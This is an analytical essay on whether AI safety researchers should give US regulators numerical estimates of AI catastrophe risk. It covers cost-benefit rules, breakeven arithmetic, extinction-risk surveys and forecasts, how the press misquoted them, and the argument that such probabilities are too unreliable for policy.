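# Whether AI safety researchers should give regulators numerical catastrophe estimates

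## What regulators ask for and the three answers a researcher can give

Before a United States agency issues a major rule, it normally estimates what the rule will cost and what harm it will prevent. The agency publishes this cost-benefit analysis in a regulatory impact assessment, the official document on the rule's expected effects. For most hazards, analysts can start from existing records, such as annual counts of road deaths or hospital admissions. An AI catastrophe, meaning an event in which artificial intelligence causes deaths on a mass scale, has never happened, so analysts have no frequency to work from. They also have no agreed reference class, the set of past events from which they would infer how often a new kind of event occurs.

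An agency that wanted to regulate against an AI catastrophe would probably consult AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. People disagree about whether those researchers should give a numerical estimate of the risk, partly because it is unclear what evidence could support one. They also disagree about strategy, because once a number is in an official file, other people will use it in ways the researcher cannot control.

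Presidents of both parties have long required agencies to compare costs and benefits. In 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to regulate only where benefits outweighed costs. Bill Clinton replaced his order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force and requires that benefits "justify" costs. The order leaves some room for descriptions in words, because it tells agencies to count quantifiable effects as fully as they usefully can, and also "qualitative measures of costs and benefits that are difficult to quantify" (quoted in McCabe, 2026, *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*).

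### The three answers

The most direct answer is a numerical catastrophe estimate, which is a probability, or range of probabilities, that a defined mass-harm event will occur within a stated period. An example is "a 1 percent chance each year that an AI system causes at least a million deaths." "A 10 percent chance that AI goes badly" is too vague to count because it specifies neither the event nor the period. Any such figure for AI is a subjective probability, meaning a person's degree of belief, because nobody can compute it from frequencies or from an accepted model. Two competent researchers can look at the same evidence and give figures hundreds of times apart without making an arithmetic mistake.

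A researcher can instead offer a qualitative characterization, which describes the risk in words such as "low" or "severe" without giving a probability. Someone who thinks the probability is unknowable can honestly do this, and agencies are used to working this way. According to official figures in The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), 36.7 percent of the 30 major rules that the White House reviewed in fiscal year 2023 did not quantify either costs or benefits. But a regulator can't calculate an expected loss from a word. "Severe but unlikely" fits a yearly probability of one in fifty and also one in fifty thousand, and those two figures lead to opposite decisions on the rule in the example below.

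The remaining option is to give a breakeven threshold, the smallest risk reduction at which a rule's benefits equal its costs. The researcher calculates the threshold, and the official judges whether the rule is likely to meet it. US agencies have used this method, also called threshold analysis, for antiterrorism rules because it doesn't require anyone to put a probability on the catastrophe. But unless the threshold is so low or so high that everyone agrees on whether the rule meets it, someone still has to judge the risk, and the researcher has left that task to an official who may know less about it.

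A researcher can also combine answers, for example by giving a threshold along with a wide range of probabilities. Another option is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of catastrophe if something else happens, such as AI systems reaching a certain capability or developers adopting a certain safeguard. Conditional forecasts matter more than they may first appear to because of what the cost-benefit formula requires.

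### From a probability to a benefit

A cost-benefit analysis has no use for the probability of catastrophe on its own. It needs the difference that the rule makes:

expected benefit = risk reduction × loss

risk reduction = baseline risk × share of the risk that the rule removes

Baseline risk is the probability of the catastrophe if the agency does not adopt the rule. What people in AI circles call "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad, is at most an estimate of this baseline. It does not measure how much of the risk a licensing scheme or a testing requirement would remove. Often it is not a clean estimate of the baseline either, because someone who answers 5 percent partly in the expectation that governments will step in has already subtracted some of the benefit the agency is trying to measure.

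A hypothetical rule costs $2 billion a year and reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would kill one million people. US agencies value preventing one expected death at about $10 million, a figure called the value of a statistical life, so the catastrophe would be a $10 trillion loss. Dividing the cost by the loss gives a breakeven risk reduction of 0.02 percentage points a year, or one chance in 5,000. If the rule removes a tenth of the risk, the baseline risk must be at least 0.2 percent a year for the benefits to cover the cost.

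Two researchers agree about the rule's cost, the death toll, the value of a life and how well the rule works, but they disagree about the baseline risk. The first thinks it is 0.01 percent a year, so the rule lowers it by 0.001 percentage points. That benefit is worth $100 million a year, which leaves society $1.9 billion worse off. The second thinks the risk is 5 percent a year, so the rule lowers it by half a percentage point. That is worth $50 billion a year, for a net gain of $48 billion.

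The net benefit in billions of dollars a year, for several baselines and several views of how well the rule works, comes out as follows:

| Baseline risk per year | Rule removes 1% of the risk | Rule removes 10% | Rule removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −1.99 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| 0.2% | −1.8 | 0 | +8 |
| 1% | −1 | +8 | +48 |
| 5% | +3 | +48 | +248 |

At a baseline of 0.01 percent, the rule would cost more than it saves even if it eliminated the risk, because it costs $2 billion a year and would save an expected $1 billion. At 5 percent, it breaks even if it removes just 0.4 percent of the risk. The baseline is nearly enough to decide whether the rule is worthwhile in those two cases, but in the middle rows the answer also depends on the share of the risk that the rule removes. If two researchers both accept a 1 percent baseline, but one thinks the rule removes a hundredth of the risk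 and the other thinks it removes a tenth, the first will calculate a net loss of $1 billion a year and the second a net gain of $8 billion. The share could also be negative, if a rule pushed AI development toward less careful firms in other countries.

The same dependence appears in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025). Jones starts from the same $10 million and reasons that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. If the risk would materialize over the next two decades, he finds that it could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year on mitigation, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". That effectiveness is the share in the second formula, which a survey of beliefs about doom does not measure.

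The period attached to a probability can matter as much as the probability. Suppose a researcher says "5 percent" and means over twenty years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.26 percent a year, and the example rule, still removing a tenth of the risk, produces a net gain of roughly $0.6 billion. If she means over a century, the yearly figure is about 0.05 percent and the rule produces a net loss of around $1.5 billion. In either case, an official who took the 5 percent as an annual figure would report a gain of $48 billion.

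The definition of the event can also change the result. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the deaths in the United States alone number some 340 million, the loss is $3.4 quadrillion, and the $2 billion rule breaks even if it reduces the risk by about one in 1.7 million a year. With a loss that large, almost any probability a person would bother to state would justify almost any rule. This may be a strong case for regulation or a sign that the method is being stretched too far. The second reading has some merit, because economists derive the $10 million figure from what people pay or accept for small changes in their own risk of death. Jones's figure of $100,000 a person is already more than average annual income, which shows how quickly the amount outgrows what people could pay as the risk rises.

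### What Circular A-4 requires

Circular A-4, written for federal agencies by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how to do this arithmetic. In its notice of the circular's 2023 revision, OMB described it as guidance on the analysis that Executive Order 12866 requires. Under the circular, agencies should express effects as sums of money whenever they reasonably can. When they can't, they may describe an effect in words.

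The original 2003 text of the circular requires more analysis of uncertainty as the stakes rise. At a minimum, an agency must describe the main uncertainties in words. The next level is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes one or more assumptions and checks whether the result changes. For a rule with economic effects of $1 billion a year or more, such as the $2 billion rule in the example, the agency must present a formal probabilistic analysis, for which it may draw on expert judgment. If important benefits remain unquantified, the agency should carry out a threshold analysis and report how small those benefits could be before the rule's costs exceeded its total benefits.

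All three of the researcher's answers therefore have a recognized place in US practice. An agency can in principle use a subjective probability from experts, but it would have to explain which experts it asked and how. Discounting complicates the analysis of a harm that may be far in the future. OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* confirms in a footnote that the circular requires agencies to use discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. A $10 trillion loss thirty years from now is worth about $4.1 trillion today at the lower rate and $1.3 trillion at the higher one, so the choice of rate alone can triple the baseline that a rule needs.

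The version of Circular A-4 in effect changed twice between late 2023 and early 2025. OMB issued the first version in September 2003, and it remained in effect for two decades. OMB released a draft revision in April 2023 and the final revision on November 9. The final revision applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, but to most final rules only from January 1, 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023).

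The revision mattered especially for catastrophes. LawAI, a research institute on law and artificial intelligence, welcomed the draft's lower discount rates and a footnote encouraging analysts to ask whether a regulation involving a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. The draft would have agencies cover all "important" effects "likely" to result from a rule, and LawAI wanted OMB to make clear that this included catastrophic threats of very low likelihood. It also wanted more than a footnote on model uncertainty (not knowing which model of the world is right), which is most of the problem with AI catastrophe.

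On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and all its accompanying documents and to reinstate the 2003 text. OMB did so on February 12 in memorandum M-25-15. Viscusi, in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, thinks any Republican administration would probably have done the same, because the changes mainly served to make it easier for rules to pass. But Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers OMB invited to assess the draft, holds that research on regulatory analysis had grown enough by 2023 to warrant a substantial update.

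The 2003 text appears to still be in force. In March 2026, Vought (2026) issued new rates for a related circular on federal programs in *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, and specified that they do not apply to regulatory analysis. The wider White House requirement for cost-benefit analysis also appears to stand, since two analysts at the Tax Law Center were still arguing that tax and transfer rules should be exempt from it when Speck (2026) reported their argument in November 2026, in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*.

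How much a favorable analysis can achieve has changed more than the circular has. Executive Order 14192 also tells agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs by eliminating old ones. As OMB explains, agencies analyze a particular rule under the 1993 order, while under the 2025 order they add up costs and cost savings across all qualifying rules. That total does not include avoided deaths. Unless it obtained an exemption, an agency that wanted the $2 billion rule would have to find $2 billion in savings elsewhere, whether the baseline risk was 0.01 percent or 5 percent. However, the order does not cover regulations that relate to a military, national security or homeland security function, and a government might well put a rule against AI catastrophe in that category.

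### Who reads the figure

"Regulators" covers several kinds of reader, and a figure that helps one may be useless to another.

The agency writing a rule needs to know how much that specific rule would reduce risk, with a documented basis. A researcher who has studied what a particular testing requirement would catch may therefore be more useful to it than one with a considered view of catastrophic risk this century. The agency may also be able to proceed without a full calculation. The National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026) explains that, under a Transportation Department rule of April 2026, officials must supply either a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned determination that the expected impact or the safety need makes one unwarranted. They may also go ahead with a rule whose analysis comes out negative if they explain why. In such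 a department, a well-argued description of the risk in words could support a rule that would fail if it relied on a weak number.

Reviewers at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that examines draft rules, compare many analyses and can question an agency about a baseline that looks high beside those in other rules. But they also work for the president. In *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) describe an inherent tension between policy-neutral analysis and OMB's job of advancing the president's priorities, and they accuse earlier administrations too of issuing favored rules without adequate analysis. They report that in October 2025 a senior OMB official dropped the analysis requirement for repealing rules that an agency considers "facially unlawful" and set a presumptive review period of 14 days. Under such a procedure, an agency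 could repeal an AI rule without anyone re-examining the probability that had justified it.

When courts later review a rule, judges use the analysis to check whether the agency considered the relevant factors or made errors of judgment. They need not accept the agency's baseline of 0.2 percent, but they need to see where it came from and why the agency preferred it to the other figures in the record. A company that challenges the rule will make sure the record contains other figures. A lone subjective probability is weak support for the agency's choice. A threshold, with reasons for thinking the rule clears it, is easier to defend because a challenger has to attack the reasons and cannot simply produce an expert with a different number.

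The role of the White House analysis also depends on the statute. In the Clean Air Act, Congress directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air pollution rules without weighing industry's costs against monetized health benefits, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). Under such a law, the White House analysis accompanies the legal decision but does not determine it.

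Legislators decide which kind of law to write, and a baseline estimate alone can be enough for that. A member of Congress who hears that many specialists put the risk of catastrophe above 1 percent has a reason to hold hearings or draft a bill, even without knowing what share of the risk any given section of the bill would remove. In this setting, p(doom) figures spread most easily. They are also most likely to be repeated without the time period or a definition of the event, because nobody has to put the number into a formula.

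### Four feared effects

Researchers worry about three effects of giving a number and one effect of withholding it. With anchoring, an official who has read "5 percent" may adjust up or down from 5 without asking whether the evidence supports a figure of that order. With selective citation, an advocate or opponent quotes the figure that suits the case and leaves out the rest of the distribution or the researcher's conditions. An official may also dismiss the number as speculation, and with it the rest of the submission, including the parts that rest on experiments. If the researcher gives no number, preventing the catastrophe becomes an unquantified benefit, which an agency describes in words beside a cost of $2 billion a year, and readers may in practice count that benefit as zero.

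## Surveys of AI extinction risk and how their figures were quoted

Selective citation is the easiest of these effects to document, because most of the figures quoted come from published surveys and anyone can compare a quotation with the original. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, produced the best-known figures by surveying AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Forecasting panels have produced other figures, mostly lower. In September 2026 current and former employees of AI companies gave personal estimates, which the press also quoted.

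### The AI Impacts surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which dealt mainly with when AI would reach various milestones. In 2022 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. In 2023 they widened the pool to six conferences and journals, wrote to about 20,000 people and received 2,778 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

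Respondents answered two questions that mentioned extinction. In one, which went to everyone, they assumed that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was one of three more direct questions, which AI Impacts assigned at random. In the general version, respondents estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control version specified human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause. The third version, which AI Impacts added in 2023, used the general wording with a time limit of 100 years.

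Most of the results below come from Grace and colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 mean for the general version, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the 2024 figures.

| Question and year | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | – |
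| General, 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| General, 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| Loss of control, 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | – |
| Loss of control, 2023 | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| Within 100 years, 2023 | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |
| All three versions, 2024 | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |
| "Extremely bad" outcomes, 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| "Extremely bad" outcomes, 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

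The medians are slightly inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than the general event, yet its median was twice as high in both 2022 and 2023. The answers differed less than the medians suggest. In 2023, 51 percent of those asked about loss of control and 47 percent of those asked the general question gave 10 percent or more, a difference that could be due to chance. People answer in round numbers, so when about half of them give 10 percent or more, a change of a few percentage points in that share can move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

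The newest result has the same quirk. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 responses (10 percent), removed those it had invited by mistake and analyzed 1,580. A journalist could truthfully report that the median answer to the general question doubled, from 5 to 10 percent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. With the three versions pooled, the share of respondents giving 10 percent or more rose from about 47 to 51 percent. Someone who wanted to show declining concern could cite the "extremely bad" question, on which that share fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023.

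Nine in ten people didn't answer, so those who fear AI may have been keener to take part. Self-selection can produce high figures. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5 percent to a slightly altered version of the general question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 2023 survey, which had a 15 percent response rate, against this objection. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents $50, partly to bring in people with no special interest in the subject, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Grace's best evidence is that people who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent.

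This makes it unlikely that the median came from respondents who were strongly worried about AI. It also weakens the case for presenting the 5 percent as expert judgment, because people who had hardly considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the 2024 sample underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journals from which AI Impacts draws its list.

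Grace describes the numbers as rough estimates that call for more dedicated analysis. She values them mainly because they disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. She also concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. AI Impacts added "disempowerment" to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity but leave people alive, and some respondents' written comments suggest they had such outcomes in mind. Grace says that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead.

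### Forecasting panels

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people selected for accuracy on short-range questions) made forecasts, argued about them in teams and could then revise them. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the question did not mention disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report a median of 0.38 percent for the 88 superforecasters and 3 percent for the AI experts. Experts on nuclear and biological risk gave 2 percent, and a group of 15 who study existential risk in general gave 4.75 percent.

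The AI experts disagreed widely among themselves. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, so a quarter of the estimates were below the superforecasters' median. The group was also small, and the 95 percent confidence interval around its 3 percent median is 0.49 to 10 percent.

The gap between the experts' median of 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent may not matter for the hypothetical $2 billion rule in the previous section if extinction is valued at $3.4 quadrillion, though people often quote the gap as if policy depended on it. Spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, the medians are about 0.04 percent a year for the experts and 0.005 percent for the superforecasters. If the rule removed a tenth of the risk, its annual benefits would be about $130 billion on the experts' figure and $17 billion on the superforecasters', both well above its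 cost. If it removed only a hundredth, the benefits would be $13 billion and $1.7 billion, and would fall slightly short of the cost on the superforecasters' figure. An official who accepts that valuation of extinction would therefore learn more from an estimate of how much the rule reduces the risk than from deciding which group to believe.

How researchers ask the question could matter far more. AI Impacts recounts that the tournament's researchers told one group of respondents the odds of some rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1-in-X". That group's probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. If any of the tournament's medians were lowered that much, the rule would fail. Grace is skeptical of the effect. She knows of only one instance, and she argues that someone who believed the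 probability was tiny but felt obliged to enter a whole number would have entered 0 or 1, not 5.

The newest forecasts are conditional. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's answers depend heavily on how fast AI advances up to 2030:

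| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold. To get a single baseline from this table, an agency would have to decide how likely rapid progress is and remove the effect of policies the forecasters already expect. Some panelists wrote that warning events would lead to protective mandates before a disaster grew that large. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

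On smaller events, the panel's superforecasters gave higher probabilities than its experts, reversing the pattern of 2022. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62 percent. A claim that superforecasters aren't worried about AI therefore needs to specify the event.

### Half of AI researchers

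The often-repeated claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent or greater chance of human extinction from AI comes from the loss-of-control question in the 2022 survey. The median answer was 10 percent, so at least half of the respondents did give 10 percent or more, but only 162 people received that version, and half of that is 81. The 149 people who received the general version gave a median of 5 percent, so the claim uses the higher of two figures for nearly the same outcome. It also omits the condition about losing control, the mention of disempowerment, and the fact that most of the researchers AI Impacts invited never replied. Readers may think the claim is about the near future, although the question set no time limit.

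The small number of respondents is the weakest of these objections. AI Impacts chose the 162 at random from the people taking the survey, so they are a fair sample of that group, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points for proportions near 50%. Nearly everyone who took the survey answered some version of the extinction questions, so critics were mistaken to conclude that only a handful had.

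The claim has better support now than when people began repeating it. The median estimate for loss of control was again 10 percent in 2023, this time among 661 people. In the 2024 survey, 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions of the question gave at least 10 percent. An accurate version of the claim would still need the words "extinction or similarly severe disempowerment" and "half of those who answered".

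### How the press reported the 2023 survey

AI Impacts released its 2023 survey results in January 2024. Within weeks, IT Brew (2024) reported, with mock relief, that experts had offered "only" an average estimate of 5 percent for human extinction. The 5 percent figure was the median, and the mean was 16.2 percent. IFLScience also called 5 percent the mean.

This is a serious error for cost-benefit analysis. Expected loss rises in proportion to the probability, so an analyst who weights all respondents equally needs the mean, which fully counts the minority of very high answers. An official who copied the supposed average from either article would understate the survey's mean by a factor of three. There are reasons to weight respondents unequally, but the analyst has to make and defend that choice.

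Gizmodo reported a 5 percent chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". Respondents asked about loss of control had given 10 percent, so the article combined the figure from one question with the wording of another. In TIME, Pillay (2024) wrote that the researchers' views varied widely but that they all agreed on the need to prioritize AI safety research. In fact, 70 percent thought society should prioritize it more than it does.

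Academic papers have also reported survey results imprecisely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of "catastrophic outcomes" above 10 percent, but that phrase could cover events far smaller than those in the survey. Grace and colleagues write in their abstract that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave "at least" a 10 percent chance, but in a later passage they write "greater than". Only "at least" can be right, because the median in the loss-of-control group was 10 percent, which would be impossible if 51 percent of that group had answered above 10 percent. IFLScience quoted the incorrect "greater than" version.

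These mistakes don't all favor one side. Quoting the median as if it were the mean makes researchers look less worried than they were, while leaving out disempowerment makes the event they were asked about look worse. Carelessness explains most of these mistakes better than deliberate distortion does.

Some writers use the figures more deliberately to play down the risk. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* correctly quotes the quartiles of the December 2024 survey as 1, 10 and 25 percent, and argues from them that the field can't agree on anything. One reader replied that 2 percent and 17 percent would call for much the same policy, and another that the optimistic forecasts partly assume governments will step in. This dispute over what the distribution implies leads into the argument that such probabilities are unfit for policy.

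Portfolio mentions another low number, from a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their primary concern in an open-ended question. The figure is easy to misuse because it reflects what researchers worry about most, not how likely they think extinction is. As Portfolio points out, a person can think that extinction has a 10 percent chance and still name misinformation first, so the 3 percent does not contradict AI Impacts.

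### Personal estimates

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him on X and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at greater than 10 percent.

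Hubinger's sentence gave an event, a period and a lower bound on the probability, and several writers kept all three. Tom's Hardware put them in its headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, and Klainerman (2026) included them in a note to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), also quoted him correctly in the body of its article, but its summary box attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and gives the period as "this decade". The box seems to combine Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. This more than doubles the annual risk, because ten percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year, while ten percent before the end of 2030 is well over 2 percent a year. The description of Brown's (2026) *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according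 to some researchers* tells readers that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade but gives no probability.

Some of the quoted figures were imprecise from the start. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the Nobel laureate and AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton sees a 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. NDTV quotes him as telling the BBC, "It doesn't seem unreasonable to me", which sounds more like he was agreeing with a number than giving his own estimate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, covers video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. In them, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, likens human survival to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 percent. The report gives no time frame for either figure.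 It does include Palisade's warning that the interviewees are not representative, since Palisade found them through its own contacts and many work on safety.

These researchers were all speaking to the public, not answering a regulator, and an official who saw their figures in the news would have to guess what the article had left out. Regulators have given such numbers too. Lina Khan gave 15 percent, described as optimism, while she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law. Quoted like that, the figure has no defined event or period, so her own agency could not have used it in an analysis of a rule.

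### The many meanings of 10 percent

NDTV presents another estimate as less alarming. More than 270 experts assessed AI risks for the MIT AI Risk Initiative and put the chance of catastrophic harm in the next five years at 10 percent if nobody introduces more safeguards. Catastrophic harm here means more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses.

This estimate is much closer to what an agency needs than most of the figures above, because it specifies an event, a period and a condition about policy. However, its definition counts either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe, and the earlier example valued a million deaths at $10 trillion, a hundred times as much. Ten percent over five years is about 2.1 percent a year. If the $2 billion rule removed a tenth of that risk, it would yield a net gain of nearly $19 billion a year for a catastrophe of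 a million deaths, but a net loss of about $1.8 billion a year for one of $100 billion in damage.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the median answer was 10 percent. The researchers caution that these answers are not independent judgments and likely echo the models' training data, which includes published expert polls. An official who checked the survey figure with a chatbot might well get an answer based on the same survey.

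By the autumn of 2026, then, someone collecting estimates of AI risk could have found the same number attached to all of the following:

| Who gave 10 percent | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, loss-of-control question (2022, 2023) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Humans can't control AI |
| AI Impacts respondents, general question (2024) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None |
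| Hubinger ("greater than") | Extinction | Ten years | None |
| Hinton, as reported by NDTV | Death of all humans | "Potentially" ten years | None |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative experts, as reported by NDTV | A million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | No added safeguards |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Death of more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress |
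| Language models | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None |

These estimates agree less than they appear to. The Hubinger and MIT estimates differ in the size of the harm by several orders of magnitude, and the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 10 percent falls to 2 percent if AI progresses slowly. In an article that Insider.gr carried in Greek, Bloomberg raised the question of whether AI will kill us all and answered "probably not", though with worryingly high odds. It based this answer on the panel's forecast, which was for the death of a tenth of humanity rather than extinction.

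### Whether fuller publication helps

A natural remedy is to publish the whole distribution with the definition and the method. Nobody appears to have tested whether this reduces misquotation. A proper test would give comparable groups of journalists or officials the same estimate in different forms, then count the errors in what they write.

The cases here give mixed evidence on whether publishing more detail leads to accurate reporting. Grace and colleagues published the question wordings, the number of respondents and the spread of answers for the 2023 survey, and reporters still confused the mean with the median and one question with another. Portfolio and SMARTmania covered the 2024 survey much better. Both gave the mean, median, number of respondents and response rate, and both kept the disempowerment wording. By then AI Impacts had published its long reply to common misunderstandings,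 which may have helped. But these are two articles in other languages by different writers, who may just have been more careful. Publishing several versions of a question also gives a selective reader more numbers to choose from.

Hubinger published no distribution or method, but writers mostly quoted his figure intact, probably because he gave the event and period in the same short sentence as the number, and separating them took effort. A researcher who gives a regulator an estimate can easily do the same, and put the spread and method in a supporting document. This doesn't guarantee that the estimate will be quoted intact, as the Los Angeles Times' summary box shows.

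Careful outlets also shorten survey findings. Portfolio's article includes a full note on method, which warns that the sample is not representative of the whole AI industry, but its one-line teaser says that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or loss of power at 10 percent or more.

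## The argument that AI extinction probabilities should not inform policy

Quoting an estimate accurately does little good if the estimate has no sound basis. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think no published probability of human extinction from AI has one. They made the case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), whose subtitle describes such figures as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

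Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if two people announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence. People often don't ask for it when the probability is about AI. Most probabilities they encounter come from some method, and they extend the same trust to ones that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic, and they argue that none of them works for extinction. The forecaster can cite the frequency of similar past events, derive the figure from a model, or offer a personal judgment and point to a good track record.

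### Past events and models

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the probability of AI extinction is much harder to estimate from past cases than insurance risks or political events are. Car insurers can use the records of similar drivers, and their risk estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on which records they choose. Political forecasting is harder. No country had ever left the eurozone when Greece seemed about to in 2015, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, suggested treating it as a case of failed negotiation, withdrawal from an international agreement or forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of this kind can be useful. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI extinction, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these helps predict whether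 anyone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

Defenders of forecasting reply that people often make useful forecasts about near-unique events. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11, while some commentators still argued that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on February 24. The crowd followed the evidence well, but the example doesn't transfer well to extinction, because Russia had attacked neighbors before, satellite images showed its troops, and the forecasters learned the answer within about ten weeks.

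A model can sometimes make up for a lack of historical data. No recorded asteroid impact has destroyed civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it, and no accepted theory covers either. Some forecasters have tried to predict when very capable AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, it doesn't help estimate the probability that people will lose control of AI.

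A forecaster's final probability has to allow for the chance that the underlying model is wrong. Since no model can supply the probability of its own failure, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that careful forecasters will end up guessing even if they start from a model. Asteroid risk estimates also include some guessing, but guessing accounts for a larger share of an AI estimate, perhaps nearly all of it.

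One reader of the essay argued that a baseline with no safety effort is harder to describe for AI than for climate policy. Climate analysts can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI companies would work on control simply because customers want systems that do what they ask. An agency could define its baseline as whatever companies would do without the new rule, much as the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked its experts to assume no added safeguards. Forecasters would then have to predict voluntary safety work as well as the technology.

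### Judgments a hundredfold apart

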